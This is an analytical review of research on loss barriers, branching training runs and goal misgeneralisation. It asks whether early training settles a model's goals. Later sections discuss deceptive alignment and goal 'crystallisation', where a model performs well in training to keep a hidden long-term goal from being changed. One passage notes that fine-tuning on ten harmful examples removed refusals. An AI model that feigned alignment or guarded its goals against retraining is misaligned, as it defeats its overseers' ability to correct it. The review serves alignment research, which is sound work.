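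In Qin's experiment, when 500 of the 50,000 copied statements in a mixture (1%) had a clause in the middle, the networks consistently learned the first-verb rule. When none did, the networks followed neither rule and scored about 25%, roughly what guessing would give. A behaviour that was the same in every run therefore depended on a tiny part of the data. But the data differed from the start of training, so the experiment doesn't show whether removing the statements with a middle clause halfway through would have had the same effect.

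*Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* changes the data while keeping the random ordering fixed. Two copies of an untrained network each trained on a different half of the images, ordered so that both saw the same category at the same time. Loss barriers appeared between the trained copies in all but the shallowest networks. This doesn't establish that different images disturb training more than reordering does, because reordering alone also sends most deep classifiers to different basins when the copies separate at the start of training.

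To test whether new data at step k changes a behaviour, developers would have to compare branches trained on the old data with branches trained on the new data. Comparing the new branches only with one another could miss a change they all share. Developers would also need to separate the effect of new information from that of extra training examples. *Percolation of Data Constraints and Reorganization of Boolean Function States* (2026) has a good design for this, using networks that learn parity (whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones). One branch gets examples it hasn't seen before, a second gets the same number of duplicates, and a third gets nothing extra.

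For deliberate retraining, a more useful question is how much retraining it takes to change the behaviour. Peng and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ten harmful examples was enough to make LLaMA2-7B-chat comply with most harmful requests. Even if every branch of that model had refused the same requests, the refusals would not have been settled in the sense that matters to someone releasing its weights.

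All of these tests require branches that differ in only one respect. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) recommends saving the weights, the optimiser's memory, the position in the data order and any outside inputs such as a teacher model, then changing one and keeping the rest matched. The optimiser's memory is easy to overlook. In Adam, a common alternative to plain SGD, it includes running averages of past gradients. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) found that disturbing these averages had effects comparable to disturbing the weights, so a checkpoint's sensitivity can't be worked out from its weights alone.

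### What studies of branches have measured

In their 2020 branching study, Fort and colleagues measured both the barrier and the disagreement between the same pairs of networks. The later the copies branched, the more closely their answers agreed, even among pairs with no barrier. This also held when the team kept the learning rate constant for 200 epochs, long enough for the distances between branches to stabilise. Measuring the barrier therefore could not show how much disagreement remained between pairs with no barrier.

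They also found that the networks were still learning useful features well after the basin was settled. At a chosen epoch they replaced the network with a linear approximation, whose outputs change in proportion to its weights, and trained that instead. If the network had already learned all the features it needed, the approximation should have done as well as the full network. It did so only when they switched after about 30 to 90 of the 200 epochs.

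*The Butterfly Effect* measures the distance between the weights of two copies of a network, the barrier between them before and after reordering neurons, the similarity of their internal activity near the output, and their accuracy when their outputs are averaged. It presents these measurements as evidence about function, but none of them compares the copies' answers directly. Earlier and larger changes to the weights led to greater internal differences, and copies with no barrier between them still differed internally. For ResNets, averaging helped more when the copies differed more, which suggests that they made different mistakes, but this pattern did not hold for vision transformers fine-tuned on CIFAR-100.

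Weight matching, which reorders one network's neurons to line up with another's, did not lower the barriers between early branches at all. *The Butterfly Effect* argues that a better search for a reordering would be unlikely to remove them, because weight matching usually lowers barriers at least somewhat, even between networks with different starting weights. This is reasonable evidence that the early branches compute different functions and don't differ only in which neuron takes which role, but comparing their answers would be more conclusive.

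Internal similarity is an unreliable substitute for that comparison. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) studies deep linear networks, in which researchers can vary the function and the internal activity separately. It tests how well one network's activity predicts another's, a common measure of similarity. On average, the predictions were only slightly better when the two networks computed the same function. Whether the activity was specific to the task mattered more.

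Two studies extend branching to the pretraining of language models. One of them, *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, makes tiny changes at ten checkpoints of a run. After a change at a sensitive checkpoint, the copy's updates came to differ from the original's by almost the full length of an update, while at a stable checkpoint they matched to within 4%. Reordering the data led to a difference of about 1.43 times the length of an update, close to the √2 we would expect for two unrelated updates of equal length. It also changed the loss on held-out text by about 0.5, compared with less than 0.06 for the tiny changes. A difference of 0.5 means that the two models make different predictions, but a smaller difference wouldn't establish that they behave alike.

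Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, compare models' predictions directly. They trained small models that predict text one character at a time, varying how much training the models shared before they branched. The more training the models shared, the less their predictions differed, and the difference followed a power law. A power law has no threshold at which behaviour suddenly becomes settled, but this one describes an average over ordinary text, so individual behaviours could still settle abruptly.

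The average also depends on the text. In other experiments, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared published models that differed only in their random seeds. The models disagreed more on specialised material, such as chess games, chemical formulas and formal proofs, than on web text. A model could therefore be nearly committed on ordinary text but much less committed on specialised material.

| Study | Runs compared | Measures |
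|---|---|---|
| Fort and colleagues (2020) | Branches from many epochs | Barrier; share of test images labelled differently |
| *The Butterfly Effect* | Copies with slightly different weights | Weight distance; barrier; internal similarity; accuracy of averaged outputs |
| *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* | Branches from ten checkpoints | Distance between updates and between weights; held-out loss |
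| Ravanbakhsh and colleagues | Branches and separate runs | Difference between predicted probabilities |
| Qin and colleagues | 50 separate runs per data mixture | Accuracy on sentences that tell two rules apart |

Fort's study branches training runs and measures the loss barriers between the resulting copies, but it tests their behaviour only on familiar images. Qin's study uses more revealing tests but doesn't branch its runs. The experiments on BERT combine revealing tests with barrier measurements, but all the copies separate at the same point, the start of fine-tuning. To find out when a behaviour becomes settled, and whether the basin settles at the same time, researchers would need to branch one run at many points and measure both the loss barrier and the difference in behaviour between the same pairs of copies.

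### Choosing a measure

The simplest measure is the share of probes on which two branches give different answers. Accurate networks agree on most inputs just by being right, so it can help to look only at mistakes. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* counts how often two networks make the same mistake, such as both labelling a dog as a cat. It doesn't count cases where one labels the dog a horse and the other a cat. Networks from the same basin shared mistakes more often than networks from different basins.

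Counting answers ignores how close each decision was. A comparison of probabilities takes this into account. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues average two models' log-probabilities, rescale the result so that the probabilities add up to 1, and calculate how much lower its loss is than the average loss of the two models. If the models give the possible answers y the probabilities $q_1(y)$ and $q_2(y)$, this comes to

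$$-\log\sum_y\sqrt{q_1(y)\,q_2(y)},$$

which is zero when the probabilities are identical. The table applies it to invented branches that either refuse or comply.

| Branch 1 refuses | Branch 2 refuses | Same most likely answer? | Difference in probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 49% | No | 0.0002 |
| 51% | 99% | Yes | 0.25 |
| 99.9% | 99% | Yes | 0.002 |

In the first row, the branches count as disagreeing although they behave almost identically. In the second, they count as agreeing although one complies about half the time and the other almost never. Both measures show almost no difference in the last row, although the second branch complies ten times as often as the first. If compliance is dangerous and many people will send the request, developers should compare the compliance rates directly. The choice of measure matters less for averages over ordinary images. Fort and colleagues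 (2019), studying ensembles, reached equivalent conclusions with label disagreement and with differences in probability.

A third option is to measure the loss on the probes along the line between two branches. The loss at each end is only coarse evidence about behaviour, since branches with the same loss can fail on different probes. The loss in between can show whether mixtures of the two branches handle the probes worse than either branch does, but there may be no barrier even when the two branches give opposite answers, as in the shape-and-background example. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) found low loss throughout large regions spanned by the endpoints of many runs. It then counted the correct predictions that networks shared, and concluded that whether two networks' weights can be mixed is only loosely related to how similar their functions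 are.

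## The argument from a settled basin to settled goals

A probe tests one input at a time. A goal is supposed to explain what an agent does across many situations, including some that nobody has thought of testing. Developers would therefore learn a great deal if they could work out from loss barriers when a model's goals are settled. The argument that they can has four premises:

1. Early training settles which basin the network will finish in.
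2. Networks in one basin compute nearly the same function.
3. The similarity extends to off-distribution inputs.
4. A network's behaviour across such inputs determines its goal.

If all four premises hold, early training settles the goal. Premise 3 is needed because "nearly the same function" does not mean nearly the same output for every possible input. Barrier measurements average over a chosen dataset, usually a familiar one, so similarity on unfamiliar inputs needs separate evidence.

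Even if this argument were sound, it would show only that branches from one half-trained network all finish with about the same goal. The half-trained network itself could have a different goal, or none. In Qin's experiment on forming questions, every run trained on the original data followed the first-verb rule when the training loss levelled off, but many later moved away from it. Developers would therefore have to finish training at least one branch and study it to find out what goal early training had settled.

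### Who reasons along these lines

None of the writers discussed here makes the whole argument. Vivek Hebbar and Evan Hubinger come close to its practical conclusion in their 2022 forum post, *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*. They call training highly path-dependent if small changes to the process can greatly change how the finished model generalises. In that case, they argue, a check on a half-trained model has a good chance of staying valid, because the model's properties tend to persist. If path dependence is low, later training may remove the properties that were checked. They imagine an agent that ends up with the wrong proxy for its intended goal in half of all runs, and ask, without answering, whether one could pause a run early and predict its outcome.

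Their post doesn't rely on basins. It mentions low-loss paths between dissimilar solutions only as a possible cause of low path dependence, presumably because a network that can move easily between solutions need not stay at the first one it reaches.

Robert Kirk's 2023 post does use linear connectivity, but reaches almost the opposite conclusion. He takes earlier studies to show that fine-tuned copies of BERT often have barriers between them, while fine-tuned copies of RoBERTa and T5, which were pretrained for longer, are connected. He infers that the largest language models of the time were more like BERT, because they had gone through their training text only once. Fine-tuned copies of such a model would then use different mechanisms and generalise differently, so pretraining would have left much of its behaviour unsettled. Kirk wrote the post in about two hours and labelled it speculative.

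Some evidence doesn't fit his contrast. In *The Butterfly Effect*, fine-tuning a small language model from later pretraining checkpoints led to higher barriers than fine-tuning it from earlier ones.

Kirk would call a training process roughly path-independent if its runs always ended up linearly connected. Someone arguing that goals settle early would call the same result early commitment. Both descriptions can be true, since events before the runs separate could matter a great deal and later events very little.

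*You Are What You Eat* also connects the geometry to generalisation. It traces how training data influences a network's internal structure through the loss landscape and the course of training. But it presents these links as something alignment researchers need to understand better, and doesn't infer goals from them.

### From the basin to unfamiliar inputs

Premise 1 has the best support, although the experiments behind it mostly use image classifiers and vary only the randomness of training. A network could still move to another basin if developers change the data, raise the learning rate or, for a language model, start training on rewards. Kirk, replying to a comment on his post, thought that pretraining could bring a model to a point of no return only if later learning rates stayed small.

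A defender can restrict the premise to one stage of training with a fixed recipe, but agents that learn from rewards are a hard case even then. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) point out in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that updating an agent's policy (the rule by which it chooses actions) changes the data it meets next. Two branches of such a run soon train on different experiences, so researchers can't vary the order of the examples while keeping the examples the same. They could make the branching experiment meaningful again by treating the different experiences as part of the randomness, but they would need new measurements to know when the barrier disappears.

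The best evidence for premise 2 is that branches from one network usually agree with each other more than separately trained networks do. Chen and colleagues also report large regions around language models in which performance is "nearly identical", but two models can get the same score with different answers.

The shape-and-background example proves that networks in one basin can give opposite answers. SGD may seldom produce such pairs, since Huang and colleagues had to search deliberately for boat-race agents that earned their points without going around the track. But ordinary ResNet-20 branches in one basin made mistakes different enough that averaging improved their accuracy. "Nearly the same function" therefore has to allow some disagreement, which could include a difference in goals.

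The best evidence for premise 3 comes from the planted-cue experiments and the BERT clusters found by Juneja and colleagues. The main objection is that the conjecture by Lubana and colleagues concerns networks that no symmetry can connect, so it doesn't imply that connected networks use the same mechanisms. They also argue that training favours simple functions, so networks trained on the same data often have similar biases. This is a reason to expect connected networks to be similar, but networks in different basins should then generalise alike too, and the basin would add little to what developers could infer from the data and the training method.

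### Different goals with the same reward

Experiments with agents show how two goals can be indistinguishable during training. CoinRun is a video game in which the player starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on many different levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agents earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. When the researchers put the coin in random places in the test levels, the agents still got past the obstacles to the right-hand end, generally ignoring the coin.

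The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agents' abilities carried over to the new levels but the intended goal didn't. They produced it in other games too:

| Game | In training | In the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin always at the right-hand end | Coin in a random place | Went to the right-hand end |
| Maze with cheese | Cheese always in the upper right corner | Cheese in a random place | Went to the upper right corner |
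| Maze with a line | Reward for reaching a yellow line | A yellow gem and a red line | Went to the gem 89% of the time |
| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys; reward for opening chests | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

The share of coins an agent collects can be misleading, because an agent that ignores the coin sometimes runs into it by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.1% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.5%. The small difference may only mean that the standard agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

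In training, "reach the coin" and "go right" earn the same reward. The shape-and-background network can represent this if s is the direction of the coin and b is the direction of the right-hand end, with +1 for right and −1 for left. The agent moves right when the network's output is positive. A network with weights (1, 0) follows the coin, and one with weights (0, 1) goes right. Every network on the line between them earns the full reward in training, so agents with these two different goals share a basin. When the coin is on the left, the agent's direction changes at the midpoint of that line, as in the original example.

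Training on more varied levels can separate the goals. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour in the test. If an agent that always goes right misses the coin in 44.5% of those levels, as the baseline agent in *CoinRun* did, its average reward falls by only 0.02 × 0.445 × 10 = 0.09 points out of 10. A difference that barely affects average reward can therefore determine which goal the agent learns. The similarly titled *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the original failure and found that training with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for agents to reach it anywhere in the level.

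Both experiments changed the levels from the start of training, so they don't show whether a late change would have worked as well. They also provide no evidence that early training determined which goal the agent learned. Langosco and colleagues report the same behaviour from several random seeds, which suggests that the levels and the training method settled the goal regardless of what happened early in each run.

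### Goals as behaviour and goals inside the network

So far, "goal" has meant a pattern of behaviour. Langosco and colleagues make this precise by asking whether an agent's path τ through a level is easier to explain as the pursuit of some reward R or as the output of a fixed rule d that pursues nothing. They compare two probabilities:

$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R),\qquad p_{\text{device}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

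Here η measures how plausible each reward or rule was beforehand. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent earns little of the intended reward in new situations, but its paths are on average more probable under the first formula than under the second.

In a small grid world, the researchers tested a policy that always went to where the target had been in training. The calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that this policy was goal-directed, the same as for a policy that found the target wherever it was. The probability was 0.07 for a policy that had memorised a route and got stuck when its starting point changed. The researchers acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, and that it is hard to say in advance how plausible each goal is.

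The same approach can compare two goals:

$$\frac{p(\text{coin}\mid\tau)}{p(\text{right}\mid\tau)}=\frac{p(\tau\mid\text{coin})}{p(\tau\mid\text{right})}\times\frac{\eta(\text{coin})}{\eta(\text{right})}.$$

If both goals make the observed path equally likely, the first fraction on the right is 1, and we learn nothing from the path about which goal the agent has. More training levels of the same kind wouldn't help.

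Even on the test levels, an agent heading for the end wall behaves like one that simply goes right, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept going right. A set of branches could therefore agree completely on levels with a solid wall and still differ on levels with a permeable one.

The other notion of a goal is something represented inside the network. *Clean vs. messy goal-directedness*, from a report by Joe Carlsmith, describes a picture in which an AI has a "goal slot" separate from a "goal-pursuing engine" made up of its knowledge, reasoning and other abilities. The CoinRun agent doesn't fit this picture well. It has an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward and guides the actor's training. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, and seeing a coin made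 no clear difference to it. But the actor walked straight through the wall, so it isn't obvious which part, if either, contains the agent's goal.

Premise 4 is true almost by definition if a goal is a pattern of behaviour. But the argument then needs strong evidence for premise 3, and similar outputs may not be enough. In the toy agent, weights of (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51) give nearly the same outputs, yet the agent moves towards a coin on its left with one pair and away from it with the other.

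If a goal is an internal representation, the premise is less secure. Hubinger's talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022) compares a model that has the goal its developers intended with one that acts as if it did in order to keep a different goal through training. The two behave identically in training. A defender can reply that they would differ in some possible situation, such as one where the deceptive model could safely stop cooperating, so behaviour across all inputs would still reveal the goal. But developers may be unable to simulate such a situation convincingly, and a loss barrier measured on training data doesn't cover it.

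Evidence from inside a network can sometimes rule out a goal. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Danesh and colleagues (2024) let CoinRun agents ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. This improved performance, but methods that used the agent's internal state to decide when to ask requested help only after the agent had already made mistakes. Further investigation suggested the internal state didn't represent the coin, and an agent that doesn't represent the coin can hardly have it as its goal. Hubinger's talk, however, mentions work that found a coin detector connected to an agent's actions, so what a network represents may depend on how it was trained.

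A model may also have no single goal. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) warns against assuming that a model which looks goal-directed in training will act coherently elsewhere. Its example is AlphaStar, a system that plays the strategy game StarCraft and adapts flexibly in ways that help it win, but is brittle in other respects. For a model like this, developers may learn more by asking which behaviours are settled than by looking for one goal that explains them all.

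### Goals that stop changing for other reasons

Goals may still settle during training even though the argument is weak. In CoinRun, the levels and the training method, rather than the basin, seem to have settled the goal. Goals might also stop changing because of what the model itself does. In *The goal-guarding hypothesis*, another section of his report, Carlsmith calls the strong form of this idea the crystallisation hypothesis.

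Hubinger's talk gives one version of the argument. Early in training, a model picks up rough proxies for what its developers want, such as moving to the right. Later it learns that it is in training and what the training rewards. If SGD then turns a proxy into a long-term goal, the model has a reason to do what the developers want for now so that it can pursue its own goal later. It then performs equally well whether that goal involves coins, stamps or paperclips, so SGD no longer pushes the proxies to change. Hubinger therefore describes them as having "crystallized".

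In symbols, let g be the weights that specify the long-term goal and c all the others. If the loss doesn't depend on g, then

$$\frac{\partial L(c,g)}{\partial g}=0,$$

and the gradient leaves g alone. Hubinger makes an exception for regularisation, a general pressure on the weights that is separate from performance. One common form, weight decay, shrinks every weight slightly at each step, and would gradually change g as well.

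Carlsmith explains the hypothesis a little differently. Once a model is trying to get as much reward as it can, for whatever reason, its goal already leads it to use its abilities in the way that earns the most reward. SGD can still improve those abilities, but changing the goal would only make the model perform worse.

Carlsmith doubts that this works if goals and abilities are mixed in the same weights. Suppose an altruist agrees to stack bricks in a desert for a million years in return for billions to give away, and throughout that time a machine adjusts the altruist's brain to reinforce good stacking. He finds it unlikely that only the skill would improve. The altruist might also come to love well-stacked bricks and be disgusted by badly stacked ones. Similarly, SGD might change a model's goal while improving its abilities.

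Another objection, which he credits to Katja Grace, is that the goal could "float around". If a model would perform equally well whether its goal was paperclips or staples, the reward wouldn't keep its goal on paperclips. And if the model could foresee that training would change its goal to staples anyway, it would have less reason to protect the original goal by performing well.

A looser hypothesis allows the model's goals to change somewhat, as long as the model would still want its future goals to succeed. Carlsmith imagines an animal-rights activist who takes a job on a factory farm to earn money for the cause. After years of reinforcement for efficient work, the activist might care less about the animals nearby but still donate the money. How much a model's goals would change in practice is an empirical question.

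These arguments depend on when a model acquires long-term goals and understands its training, not on when a loss barrier disappears. Both could happen long after the basin is settled. Hubinger's account assumes high path dependence, although he said he leaned slightly towards low path dependence.

If crystallisation worked as cleanly as the formula describes, models with different goals could share a basin. Two models with the same c and different g would have equal loss along the line between them, provided that every goal in between also gave the model a reason to perform well. Measuring the barrier between them would then not show which goal had crystallised in either model.

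### From different basins to different goals

A loss barrier between two networks also doesn't show that their goals differ. Two networks that differ only in the order of their neurons can have a barrier between them, yet they behave identically, so they have the same goal if a goal is a pattern of behaviour. They also represent the same things, though in different neurons.

If no symmetry removes the barrier and the conjecture by Lubana and colleagues is right, the two networks use different mechanisms. But agents can use different mechanisms to pursue the same goal. One could recognise a coin by its colour and another by its shape, and both would collect ordinary coins wherever they were. They would choose differently, though, between a gem of the coin's colour and a coin-shaped object of another colour. Whether we then say that they had different goals all along depends on how finely we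 describe a goal.

The CoinRun agents trained from different seeds may be a real example. Separately trained deep classifiers usually end up in different basins before alignment. If these agents did too, then agents in different basins all moved to the right. Testing this would require measuring the loss barriers between the agents.

### When a shared basin is good evidence

Even if sharing a basin does not guarantee similar behaviour, it can be evidence of it. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more often networks that behave similarly share a basin than networks that behave differently.

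From the averages and spreads given earlier, we calculate that two BERT copies chosen at random typically differ by about 17 percentage points on the lexical overlap pairs. (This is the root mean square, which gives large differences extra weight.) Two copies from the larger group typically differ by about 16 points, and two copies from different groups by more than 23. So knowing that both copies are in the larger group hardly narrows the likely difference between them, though a large difference is more likely if they are in different groups.

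The evidence is better when researchers have already found the same link in similar models, with the same training method and the same kind of behaviour. A link between barriers and shortcuts in BERT is weak grounds for predicting when a chat model will deceive its users. The neurons in the networks being compared should also have matching roles, either because the networks branched from one network or because researchers have aligned the neurons.

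The barrier also depends on the data used to measure it. For CoinRun, researchers should include levels with the coin in random places, since both goals lead to the same behaviour on the training levels. Even then, agents with opposite behaviour may have no barrier between them if mixing their weights has the same effect as mixing their outputs.

Finally, the evidence is weaker if someone has trained or selected the networks to have no barrier. Lion and colleagues' distilled students stayed connected while learning from teachers in other basins. A developer who keeps only connected models may likewise end up with models that still behave differently.

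Developers should run good behavioural tests where they exist. Measuring the barrier is more useful when those tests are hard to run. A developer with a hundred branches could group them by the barriers between them, test a few from each group, and test more if branches in the same group behave differently. A CoinRun test takes only one game with the coin in a new place, so there would be little reason to measure the barrier first.
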